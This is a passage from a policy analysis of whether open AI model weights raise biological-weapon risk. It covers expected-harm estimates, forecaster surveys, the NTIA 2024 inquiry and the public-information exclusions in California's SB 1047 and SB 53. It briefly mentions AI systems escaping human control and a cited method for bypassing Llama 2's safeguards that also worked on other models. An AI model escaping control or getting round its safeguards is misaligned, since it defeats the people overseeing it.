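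He also valued each death at $1 million to $10 million, to account for the wider economic damage of a pandemic. The table uses his figure of 30 million deaths and his dollar values, and varies only the probability.

| Added chance of a pandemic each year | Expected deaths each year | Expected cost each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 300 | $0.3 billion to $3 billion |
| 0.01% | 3,000 | $3 billion to $30 billion |
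| 0.1% | 30,000 | $30 billion to $300 billion |
| 0.33% | About 100,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| 1% | 300,000 | $300 billion to $3 trillion |

If publishing a model's weights were worth $30 billion a year more to the world than selling access to it, release would break even at an added chance of an attack of between 0.01% and 0.1%, depending on the dollar value placed on each death. Someone who estimates the added chance at 0.001% should therefore favor release, while someone who puts it at 1% should want the weights kept private. The record of past attacks can't settle which estimate is right.

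Greenblatt thought the probability depended heavily on how many reasonably competent people want to cause a pandemic. One reader objected that terrorists seldom try to kill as many people as possible, since hardly anyone uses the easier ways to do great damage. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk substantially, but said it was hard to confidently rule out a few slightly competent attempts, which was all his low probabilities required. Another reader thought 0.1% was too low.

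The figures also apply only once open models can significantly help amateurs. A legislator in 2024 would have had to multiply them by the chance that open models would reach that level while the law was in force. A 10% chance, for example, would reduce 100,000 expected deaths a year to 10,000.

Righetti reached a lower total with a more explicit model. Without new safeguards, AI help in the laboratory and with planning raised his estimate from 2,000 expected deaths a year to 14,000, with a 90% range of about 1,200 to 305,000. The median estimate among his reviewers was 8,000. Righetti assumed a larger rise in probability than Greenblatt did, but he also assumed that a typical epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, a twelfth of Greenblatt's figure. The estimates therefore depend as much on the assumed severity as on the assumed probability, and there is little evidence for either assumption.

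Greenblatt thought the benefits of releasing such models would probably outweigh the deaths from biological weapons. He was more worried that powerful AI systems might escape human control, which he gave a roughly 30% chance. He thought open weights would reduce that danger by helping outside safety researchers and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He called release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit and would not campaign for it, but he also thought people who shared his main worry should not campaign against it. The expected-harm argument therefore doesn't automatically favour restriction, because a calculation that includes one large, speculative risk has to include others, and those may favour release.

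### What forecasters expected

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Results were similar for another 22 participants who were "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The researchers also asked how the risk would change if AI systems reached various levels of ability by early 2026.

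| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is a forecast about a hypothetical, not a measurement. The estimates are also somewhat inconsistent. Half of all non-experts being able to make a live virus would seem much more alarming than a model getting a high score on a test, yet the median expert put the risk at 1.25% for the former and 1.5% for the latter. Perhaps the experts thought that a model with such a score could help with many viruses besides influenza, or perhaps people can't judge risks this small precisely enough for the difference to be meaningful.

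In the scenario with safeguards, governments required the most advanced models to be closed, developers protected them against attempts to get round their safeguards, and major economies made DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. Together these measures lowered the experts' estimate to 0.4%, most of the way back to 0.3%. Because the experts considered the measures together, the estimate doesn't show how much of the reduction came from keeping weights closed. Greenblatt thought that much better DNA screening alone could remove most of the risk from the first models able to help amateurs, and screening would protect against users of both open and closed models.

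The Forecasting Research Institute then worked with SecureBio to test existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test in April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Even specialists had been wrong by more than five years, which strongly supports the premise that findings about AI models go out of date quickly.

Taken literally, the experts' answers now implied a 1.5% risk for 2028. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters at least four months later for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median estimate was still 0.3%. The two groups were not the same, and the later survey's definition was slightly broader because it also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, the comparison suggests that the test result alarmed people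 less once it had happened than when it was hypothetical, unless many of the forecasters hadn't heard about it.

Half of the 77 estimates lay between 0.005% and 1%, a two-hundredfold range. "Human-caused" covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so not all of the 0.3% was a risk of terrorism.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which novices tried laboratory tasks with or without LLMs. The median forecast was that 27% of the people with LLMs would complete the core tasks, but only about 5% did. These forecasters overestimated how much models would help people at a laboratory bench, although those in the earlier survey had underestimated how well models would do on a test. Anyone who infers practical danger from test scores could also overestimate that help. After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up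 survey lowered their estimate of the risk and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

### A danger that is always one model away

Sceptics complained that advocates could always defer the claim. If a test found the latest model harmless, advocates could say the danger lay in the next one, and they could repeat this after every test. Test results could not support such a claim, because none could count against it.

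The advocates' best answer is to say in advance which results would matter. Righetti defined his danger level by two findings: that AI enabled another 10% of people with science degrees to synthesise influenza in a randomised trial, and that it helped people write attack plans that a panel like RAND's would rate "satisfactory". None of RAND's plans came close to that rating in 2023, so on this definition the models RAND tested were below the threshold. Anyone could repeat the exercise with newer models.

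Forecasters can commit themselves in the same way. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25% of people with LLMs succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them. Their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%. It had fallen after the real trial, so these forecasters treated a null result as evidence against the danger, though not as proof of safety.

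A government could tie a rule to such results, restricting open releases only if a model crossed a set threshold. This would also answer much of the complaint that advocates wanted rules now based on evidence about later models, because only the legislation would come early. But trials take months, and somebody has to pay for them and choose the threshold. Relying on a quick written test might restrict models that give little practical help, while developers may publish the next model before a laboratory trial is finished.

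### Temporary rules

The blogger 1a3orn doubted that a temporary rule would stay temporary, because regulators tend to avoid risk and many campaigners wanted the limits on computing power to become stricter over time. 1a3orn would have worried much less if safety groups had credibly promised to push for looser limits whenever tests found larger models safe.

A legislature can partly answer this objection by giving a law an expiry date, or by writing it so that the limits rise automatically as models pass their tests. It can also repeal a bad law, whereas a developer can't recall model weights once they are released. But repeal needs votes, and an industry can lose years of work waiting for them. The objection is even fairer against advocates who want early restrictions partly as a precedent for later ones. Greenblatt found the argument from precedent unconvincing because it means starting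 a large political fight over a restriction that its supporters may not much value for its own sake.

### The benefits of openness

Advocates who counted the expected deaths from open models often said much less about what people would lose without those models. That loss is hard to measure. *Beyond the Binary* notes that few studies have examined the economic impact of advanced open models, so it uses an estimate that open science in general adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the European Union's economy. Much of that amount has nothing to do with AI. Some of the benefits aren't economic. Astral Codex Ten points out that only an open model can truly belong to its user, which could matter a great deal if people come to depend on AI for most of their work.

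Greenblatt counted the economic benefits but doubted that they were large enough to outweigh the deaths. At his figure of 100,000 deaths, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% more than offering the same model through a company's servers. This is the right comparison because most of a model's value doesn't depend on whether people can download it.

Open weights may also benefit safety research less than Greenblatt assumed. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, a rule that applied only to the most capable models would hinder that research little. Greenblatt answered that researchers did use some fairly large models and would probably use bigger ones as their tools improved. But he agreed that open weights would be much less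 valuable if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

### Waiting for the first attack

Astral Codex Ten accepts that open weights probably can't last but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. The essay argues that AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An attack that would have killed one person will kill two, and governments will react strongly, as they usually do after a disaster. Until then, people get the benefits of open models, and safety groups save their influence for dangers that would give no such warning.

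The essay also gives the main counterargument, that biological attacks are so rare and AI progress so fast that there might be no small attack before a large one becomes possible. RAND's figures include 36 biological attacks, or roughly 0.7 a year. If attacks happened at random at that rate, there would be about a 49% chance of a whole year without one. An attack could also serve as a warning only if people could tell that the attacker had used AI. Astral Codex Ten replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that criminals using open models to break into computers will alarm governments first in any case.

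Computer crime might well prompt governments to act, but they wouldn't learn from it how much biological risk the models already released posed. A ban passed after the first attack would stop later releases, but anyone who had downloaded the model used in the attack would still have it.

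## How the federal inquiry into open weights weighed biological risk

In 2024, NTIA had to advise the president on whether fears about future models justified restricting open weights before anyone had used such a model in an attack. Its evidence came mostly from interested parties and published research.

### A month for comments

The Federal Register notice gave people 30 days to answer nine sets of questions. None mentioned biological weapons. In the closest one, NTIA asked how governments or other groups could use open weights to create security risks, including threats to public health, and how those risks compared with the risks from closed models and other software. NTIA also asked how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, and whether anyone can regain control of weights after their release.

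The agency also held two public events with policy and technology experts. NTIA based its findings largely on all this feedback, according to its full report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The RAND and OpenAI studies were only two months old when the comment period closed.

### What safety and biosecurity groups told NTIA

In its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security agreed with sceptics that public evidence suggested the LLMs of the time did not substantially help people plan biological attacks, and that writing a competent plan is very different from being able to carry it out. But it called those models' abilities "a poor proxy" for the abilities of models in the near and medium term.

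It gave several reasons for this. LLMs were improving quickly, and the experts with GPT-4 in OpenAI's trial had scored higher for accuracy on all five tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant. No study had measured how much help people could get from a model trained specifically on relevant scientific papers, or from an LLM and a biological design tool used together. The center also thought that laboratory automation was probably making practical skill less of a barrier. Its examples were of machines doing research tasks, which does not show that a novice could use them to make a weapon.

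The gap in research on design tools was the most important of these points, because neither RAND nor OpenAI had tested one. The center's main example was Evo, an open tool that works with DNA, RNA and proteins. As a precaution, Evo's developers had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Less than a month after its release, someone had trained it further on data from a class of viruses that infect humans. The example shows that excluding data from training offers little lasting protection once a model's weights are public, though it doesn't show that anyone made Evo dangerous, since researchers commonly use these viruses in gene therapy.

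Despite these worries, the center did not ask for immediate restrictions. It suggested that the Commerce Department might be able to use its existing export control powers to stop developers from publishing dangerous weights, since those powers can also cover information shared inside the United States. It wanted officials to work out which abilities would justify such a step, how to keep the rule narrow, and whether people could get similar models from abroad, so that the government would have a rule ready if it needed one.

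Another safety group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, also thought that current systems probably posed no catastrophic risk. MIRI's *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) argued that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or rule out unexpected abilities afterwards, which is a problem for any policy based on testing. MIRI was mainly concerned about people losing control of powerful AI, so its submission added little to the evidence on biological risk.

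The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended better methods for predicting when highly capable AI might arrive. It also recommended keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

### What the defenders of openness told NTIA

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, warned against broad regulation of open models "based on speculative risks". It compared open models with closed ones and the internet, and concluded that the risks needed more rigorous research. It was more confident about the benefits, which included spreading power beyond a few companies and letting outsiders examine how models work. Businesses had told its researchers that frequent changes to closed models and their terms of use made it hard to keep products stable. But the group acknowledged that the success of open-source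 software did not guarantee that open AI models would turn out as well.

Meta (2024) opposed restrictions but conceded that "not necessarily every model should be open sourced". Meta had limited who could use Audiobox, a model that generates speech and other audio, partly because people might impersonate others with it. It asked the government to standardise descriptions of threats, tests and thresholds so that companies could measure risk consistently. In principle, a company following such standards might decide not to publish a model that failed them.

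Meta also argued that closed models create "an illusion of security", because thieves can steal their weights or employees can leak them. This is a good reason to protect closed models better, but it doesn't make them as risky as open ones, because stolen weights may reach only one group unless the thief publishes them for everyone.

Meta's other main argument was that other countries would fill the gap if the United States stopped its companies from publishing weights. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, similarly thought restrictions would make American companies less competitive without reducing the risk. Both pointed to the government's earlier attempts to control encryption software. Meta said many of the export restrictions had been counterproductive and that officials had eventually rolled them back.

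The Johns Hopkins center agreed that the history of encryption was a "cautionary tale". It's a strong warning that controls on software may not work, especially if foreign developers don't follow them. But it isn't evidence of how dangerous a future biological model would be, so it is more relevant to a rule's burden and effectiveness than to whether one is needed.

Researchers from Stanford and Princeton brought the marginal-risk framework of Kapoor and colleagues into the inquiry through Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024).

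These groups disagreed mainly about what the government should do while the evidence was uncertain, and less about the facts. Neither Johns Hopkins nor MIRI claimed that existing chatbots posed a catastrophic risk, and Meta didn't claim that every future model would be safe to publish.

### Safeguards, design tools and laboratories

NTIA accepted the safety groups' argument that users can easily remove an open model's safeguards. It thought closed models were better protected, even when customers could fine-tune them through an API, because the companies can check customers' training data and mix in examples that reinforce the model's safety training.

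NTIA did not know how much extra danger this difference would create in biology and listed the question as one that needed more research. It also noted that developers might weaken a model's ability to produce dangerous information before releasing the model, but thought researchers understood too little about how well such methods work.

Open models can also affect the safety of closed ones. NTIA cited researchers' discovery that a method for bypassing Llama 2's safeguards also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. The discovery could help attackers as well as companies trying to fix their models, and NTIA counted this kind of research as both a risk and a benefit of openness.

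NTIA followed Sandbrink's distinction between biological design tools and LLMs. Some of the design tools had only a few hundred million parameters, so a rule based only on the executive order's size threshold would miss them.

Size was becoming a poor guide for LLMs as well. NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on several tests, with about a ninth as many parameters. NTIA wanted officials to look at other features too, including a model's training data and its performance on particular tasks.

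The sceptics' argument about laboratory work also appears in NTIA's report. NTIA wrote that information about how to design a weapon "may not be the highest barrier" to making one, because people also need expertise and equipment to produce a biological agent. It added that the availability of materials, the motives of possible attackers and existing laws all affect the danger. But it presented these as matters for experts to assess, and did not claim that they made the risk from open models small.

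### The claim that no current model offers uplift

After describing fears that open models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, NTIA wrote that, compared with sources on the internet, "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks". This claim is much more confident than the rest of this part of the report.

NTIA's footnote to this sentence gives a "counterpoint" instead of supporting evidence. The counterpoint is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. NTIA doesn't explain how AlphaFold might help someone make a weapon. But if AlphaFold is an exception, the claim is too broad, at least for specialised biological models.

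RAND's study did not establish this claim, though a reader could easily assume it did because NTIA cited the study several times in the surrounding paragraphs. RAND had tested only two chatbots from the summer of 2023, and only on planning biological attacks, whereas NTIA's sentence covers all four kinds of weapon and every model available in July 2024. By then developers had released a new generation of models, including Llama 3, whose progress NTIA described elsewhere in the report.

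RAND had also left the chatbots' safeguards in place, whereas the executive order counted a model with dangerous abilities as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards against their use. In OpenAI's trial, experts using a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse scored higher on average. The difference was not statistically significant, but it does not support the claim that the model offered no uplift.

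NTIA was more careful elsewhere in the same discussion. Shortly before the sentence, it wrote that the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines "remains unclear", and shortly after, it warned that earlier evaluations might not have covered all the available models. It cited RAND for both statements, and both fit the evidence. If it was unclear how open models compared with search engines, NTIA could not also know that no open model was more useful than a search engine.

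The evidence supported a narrower claim, that controlled studies had not found a statistically significant benefit from the chatbots they tested. A reader who saw only NTIA's version could reasonably think that the government had ruled out uplift from every existing model. NTIA's recommendation didn't depend on that sentence, however. The agency chose to monitor open models because it thought the evidence was insufficient, and this choice would have made less sense if it had already established that there was no uplift.

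### Monitoring instead of restriction

NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them. It thought restricting models trained on biological data might make biological weapons harder to develop. But restrictions could slow safety research and push investment abroad, and some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. If the government left open weights to the market, a model that created new biological dangers could reach anyone from a foreign government to an amateur.

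NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence about models, compare that evidence with thresholds set for particular risks, and act if a model crossed them. In the meantime, it recommended against restricting the publication of weights, arguing that a ban would also stop researchers from learning about the risks and benefits of open models.

This last argument has a difficulty, because evidence from an open release comes too late to prevent that release. NTIA's answer was to study the most advanced closed models first and prepare a response during the "policymaking runway", its term for the months or years before open models catch up.

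The plan would work only if officials could test models well and act within that time. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. It wanted more technical staff, more outside research and, where the law allowed, compulsory audits of some closed models. It also set a demanding standard for restricting open weights, whose marginal risks would have to "substantially outweigh" their marginal benefits. A model whose marginal risks only slightly exceeded its marginal benefits would therefore not qualify for restriction.

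An appendix illustrates how an agency might make the decision for weapons in general. The table below shows NTIA's possible responses, which depend on how much training a person would need to make a weapon with AI's help and where they could get the materials. "Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models of certain kinds. "Materials" means restricting physical supplies, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on the data customers use to adapt closed models.

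| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | No action |
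| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

NTIA would consider restricting models mainly when AI had made weapons accessible to people with little training. In its table, NTIA never suggests restricting a model that only someone with a doctorate could use to make a weapon. In many cases it also treats controls on materials as an alternative to controls on models, which fits the sceptics' view that information is only one of the obstacles.

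An agency couldn't have used either of the January 2024 studies to decide which column of NTIA's table a model belonged in, because both tested only written work. NTIA wanted experts to consider how much help a model added, but didn't say how much would justify acting. It described the whole table as an example and left the real thresholds to specialists, so its report doesn't specify a test result at which the government should stop a developer from publishing weights.

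### How each side could claim the report

Companies could keep publishing weights, which was the result that mattered most to defenders of open models in 2024. NTIA had used the marginal-risk approach they favoured, described the benefits of openness at length, and suggested that the government might subsidise open models. They could also quote its sentence about current models as an official response to claims that chatbots were already helping people make biological weapons.

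Safety groups could point out that NTIA hadn't declared open models safe. It had agreed that users can strip out safeguards, that nobody can reverse a release and that future models might be dangerous. It had also recommended that the government keep the option of restricting them, and wrote that the evidence did not show that restrictions "will never be appropriate in the future".

Both readings are accurate, but the report was more useful to the defenders of openness. When the evidence was insufficient either way, NTIA let developers keep publishing weights. To change that, advocates of restriction would have to produce significant evidence of danger, and the government had not yet built the system to gather it.

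Some of the submissions clearly influenced the report. NTIA quoted the Johns Hopkins center's account of Evo in its discussion of design tools, and it cited the Center for Democracy & Technology's comment on the difficulty of monitoring modified models. It's harder to tell which submissions, if any, influenced the recommendation. The Johns Hopkins center had advised the government to prepare restrictions without imposing them, the Center for AI Policy had wanted better monitoring, and Meta had asked for common tests and thresholds. All of these ideas resemble parts of NTIA's plan, but the agency may have reached a similarly cautious position on its own.

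### Federal policy in the following year

The federal government continued to leave open weights unrestricted over the next year, under two presidents. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights, although the Johns Hopkins center had suggested export controls as a possible tool against dangerous open models. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order the same month. In May, the department announced that it would rescind the export rule, days before companies would have had to start complying with most of it.

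The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, went further than NTIA by making it a federal goal to encourage open models. It argued that American open models could become global standards, much as Meta had told NTIA.

The export rule and the Action Plan both agreed with NTIA's report, but that doesn't show that the report caused either policy. It may have had some influence on the export rule, since NTIA is part of the department that issued it. The case that it influenced the Action Plan is weaker, because the administration that wrote the plan had revoked the order behind the inquiry and had its own commercial and geopolitical reasons for favouring open models. The plan addressed biological risk in other ways. It called for government evaluation of advanced AI systems for national security risks, and it required institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic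 DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

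## The public-information exclusion in SB 1047

NTIA could leave marginal risk as a principle for experts to apply case by case, but California's legislators needed wording that a court could enforce. By the time SB 1047 passed, they had written the principle into the bill's definition of "critical harm". Under the public-information exclusion, a harm did not count as critical if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get without a very large AI model.

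The exclusion mattered because the bill's strictest duties, to assess a model before release and withhold it if it was dangerous, depended on the definition of critical harm. An excluded harm would not have counted in that assessment, however many people it might kill. The developer would still have had to write a safety protocol and pay for annual audits, even if all the information the model could provide was already public.

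### Four kinds of critical harm

In the final text, the California Legislature listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it
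- other grave harms of comparable severity

For cyberattacks, the model had to carry out the attack or give precise instructions for it. The item on weapons had no such condition, so vaguer help with a biological weapon could count if it was material. The bill did not define "mass casualties". A biological attack that caused enormous economic damage but few deaths would probably have qualified only under the last item.

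### From "significantly more difficult" to "an ordinary person"

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between February and September 2024, and the test for marginal risk changed several times. According to *SB 1047* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 20 version, the bill then dealt with "hazardous capabilities". A model had one if people could use it to cause a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". This test was close to a legal definition of uplift, and it covered every kind of help.

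The California Legislature adjusted the baseline in the June 5 version of the bill. By then, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" for a large model by giving reasonable assurance that it had no hazardous capability. The baseline was now an attacker who had no access to a non-exempt covered model but might still have an exempt one. Help that an exempt model could give equally well would therefore no longer have counted.

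Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced this test because it exempted too much. The committee's analysis for its June 18 hearing, *SB 1047* (2024), says that an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree might have fallen outside the bill, since a person could do the same thing with a knife. Senator Wiener and the bill's sponsors said they had meant to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore wrote a narrower exemption for harms from a model's output "if the information is otherwise publicly accessible". The Assembly amended the bill on June 20, according to FastDemocracy.

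The committee called its solution imperfect. It thought advanced AI would in effect inherit some of the protections of Section 230, the federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. It also pointed out that information found online might have come from another advanced AI model. Wiener agreed to keep working on the wording.

The June clause had another weakness, because almost every published scientific paper is publicly accessible. A developer could have claimed the exemption for a model that combined specialist papers into a plan, even if very few people could have done the same. The August amendments addressed this. According to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, information now had to be reasonably accessible by an ordinary person,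 "not only by people with highly specialized skills".

The final text also required the information to be available from a source other than a covered model or its derivatives. This partly addressed the committee's concern about information from other AI models. It left open whether a web page counted as such a source if its author had copied the text from a covered model.

### Causing and materially enabling

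Developers could also avoid responsibility if their models had contributed too little to the harm. The committee's June draft covered harms that a model "caused or enabled", which the final version narrowed to "caused or materially enabled". The definition also excluded harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. If someone combined the model with other software, the harm counted only if the model contributed materially to that software's ability to cause or enable it.

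The bill did not define "materially", and two explanations of the August text describe the test differently. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would consider whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause" of the harm, meaning that the attacker would not have caused the harm without it. Calvin gave the example of an attacker who got no help from the developer's model and could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. He thought the developer would not be liable in that case under ordinary tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

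The two explanations agree about a useless model but might disagree about one that is helpful but not essential. Suppose a group could make a weapon in four years without a model and in two years with it. On a strict but-for test, the developer would escape liability if the group would have kept working for the full four years without the model. Under Calvin's example, the developer would have no such defence, because the model did help. A court would have had to decide how much help was material.

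The but-for test might also have undone part of the exclusion. A developer could not have shown that information was public by pointing to a rival's covered model. But it could have argued that its own model made no difference because the attacker would have used the rival's model instead. If the rival could argue the same, neither company would be responsible. Courts have ways of handling harms with more than one sufficient cause, but the bill did not specify one.

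The bill's wording about altered copies also posed a problem for open models. Its definition of a derivative included a copy that someone had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for $200 might fall outside the definition. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* treated any modified version as a derivative. The developer could perhaps have been responsible on either reading if releasing the original model had materially enabled the harm.

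To hold a developer liable for a critical harm, the state's Attorney General would have had to prove a violation, such as a failure to take reasonable care. Relevant evidence would have included the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risk. For a violation that caused death or injury, the maximum civil penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, that would have been $10 million or $30 million. The state could also have sought damages.

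### Four cases

In each of these cases, assume that an attacker used a covered model and caused mass casualties with a biological weapon.

The exclusion would most clearly have applied where a model repeated facts from an encyclopedia that anyone can open. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* gives a similar example of instructions that are "easily googleable". The developer could still have been responsible for any other material help the model gave.

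A model might find obscure, scattered papers, work out which ones to trust and combine them into a plan that otherwise only an expert could have produced. Calvin used almost this case as his example of a critical harm. His reading fits the bill's text if "the information" means the finished plan, which an ordinary person could not have found anywhere. A developer might have replied that "the information" meant the individual facts, all of them in papers that anyone could download. The words "ordinary person" make this reply weak, so the exclusion probably would not have applied. That was not certain, because a sponsor's explanation does not bind a court.

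The exclusion would have applied to information that an ordinary person could reasonably have got from a model below the bill's thresholds, because such a model was a source other than a covered model. This part of the clause was very generous to developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of June 2024 had used about a tenth of the computing power that would make a model "covered". If so, the exclusion would have applied to whatever GPT-4 would tell an ordinary user.

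The baseline would also have risen as smaller models improved. A company might have trained a small model on a covered model's answers, and the small model would apparently not have been a derivative because it was not a copy of the large one. A court would still have had to settle some questions of fact, such as whether information is reasonably accessible if the smaller model gets it right only one time in ten.

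The hardest case is interactive troubleshooting, in which an attacker describes a failed experiment and the model suggests what went wrong. The scientific principle might be in a textbook, but nobody has published a diagnosis of that particular failure. A developer could have argued that a patient reader would have found the principle. The Attorney General could have answered that the model supplied a judgement that otherwise required an experienced scientist. The court would also have had to decide whether one useful suggestion among hundreds had materially enabled the attack. Developers had little published research to guide them before release, since neither RAND nor OpenAI had tested whether models helped with practical work.

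### Known, findable or usable

Much of the uncertainty came from the word "accessible". Some critics of the bill feared that courts would interpret it to mean what an ordinary person already knows. In tort law, the ordinary person has common sense but no technical training, so even basic biology might have fallen outside the exclusion. This interpretation fits the text poorly, because people can access a great deal of information that they don't already know.

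The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* seems to treat information as accessible if an ordinary person could find it. Calvin's explanation suggests that the person must also be able to use it without special skills. The difference matters when a model explains a paper that anyone can download but only a virologist can follow. Under the first reading, the model is passing on public information, but under the second it has added something the public did not have.

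The sceptics and the safety advocates had argued over the same issue, namely what a chatbot adds to published research. The August wording moved the bill towards the advocates' position but did not settle the dispute.

Critics found the stricter meaning unfair. A lecturer who explained the paper well in a public video would probably face no liability if a viewer misused the explanation, but the developer of a model that gave the same explanation might. Defenders answered that a model can do more than a lecturer on video, because it can work with one person through a whole project. If a human tutor had done that for someone who then carried out an attack, investigators would want to know what the tutor had understood. This argument works well for long, interactive help, but it does little to justify liability for a single clear explanation.

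### Predicting liability

The exclusion addressed the simplest form of the opponents' objection. If a model only repeated what ordinary people could already find, the bill would not have held its developer responsible for what they did with it. Opponents confident that models did nothing more had little to fear from the clause on biological weapons, apart from the cost of testing and audits. But some opponents counted anything in the scientific literature as freely available, and legislators rejected that view in the August amendment.

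Developers could accept the principle and still find it hard to apply in advance. In comments on an earlier version of the bill, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers could not foresee every misuse and that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm". The exclusion did not remove this problem, because a developer would have had to predict what information a court might later decide, after many deaths, an ordinary person could have found. The bill also did not specify whether the court should consider what was public when the developer released the model or when the attack took place. The difference would matter most for open models, which can stay in circulation for years.

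Courts routinely apply the standard of reasonable care, and the bill did not require developers to predict everything correctly. If a developer had compared how ordinary people performed with its model and with the internet alone, and found no meaningful difference, the test would have been good evidence of care even if a court later disagreed about what information was publicly accessible. Vetoing the bill did not give developers certainty. As the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out, ordinary tort law already made them liable for failing to take reasonable care, and it contained no special exclusion for public information.

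The complaint about unpredictability was therefore strongest for interactive troubleshooting, where the bill's wording was unclear and developers had little evidence to rely on. Sceptics most often had in mind output that restated public facts, for which the complaint was weakest.

### The wording of SB 53

SB 53, the narrower law that California adopted in 2025, has a different exclusion. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the law concerns "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For biological and other such weapons, the definition requires that the model provide "expert-level assistance".

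The exclusion covers information publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, and no longer mentions an ordinary person. The committee listed the exclusion among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. The table shows how the two exclusions would probably apply, including in an added case where a model closely repeats a paper that only specialists can follow.

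| Case | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Restated encyclopedia entry | Excluded | Excluded |
| Specialist paper, closely repeated | Unclear | Excluded |
| Expert synthesis of obscure papers | Probably not excluded | Probably not excluded |
| Information found only in a smaller general-purpose model | Excluded if an ordinary person could get it there | Not excluded |
| Interactive troubleshooting | Unclear | Probably not excluded |

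The SB 53 test is easier to apply because a court can compare the model's answer with the public source. Under SB 1047, the court would have had to imagine what an ordinary person could do. The SB 53 test also makes the synthesis case clearer, because a finished plan does not look much like the scattered papers it was drawn from. But "substantially similar" is still a matter of degree. A plain-language explanation of a technical paper has the same content in a very different form, so lawyers could argue either way.

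SB 53 treats smaller models in almost the opposite way to SB 1047. It defines a foundation model by its broad training data, general output and adaptability, with no minimum size, so a developer can't use an older or smaller chatbot to show that information was already public. This stops each new chatbot from expanding what counts as public when the next one is assessed. But a specialised biological design tool might not meet the definition, so its output could still count as a public source.

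The exclusion matters less in SB 53, because that law does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and it sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million. A developer that misjudges what is publicly accessible might leave a risk out of its reports, whereas under SB 1047 the same mistake could have led it to release a prohibited model.

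## The campaign over SB 1047 and the veto

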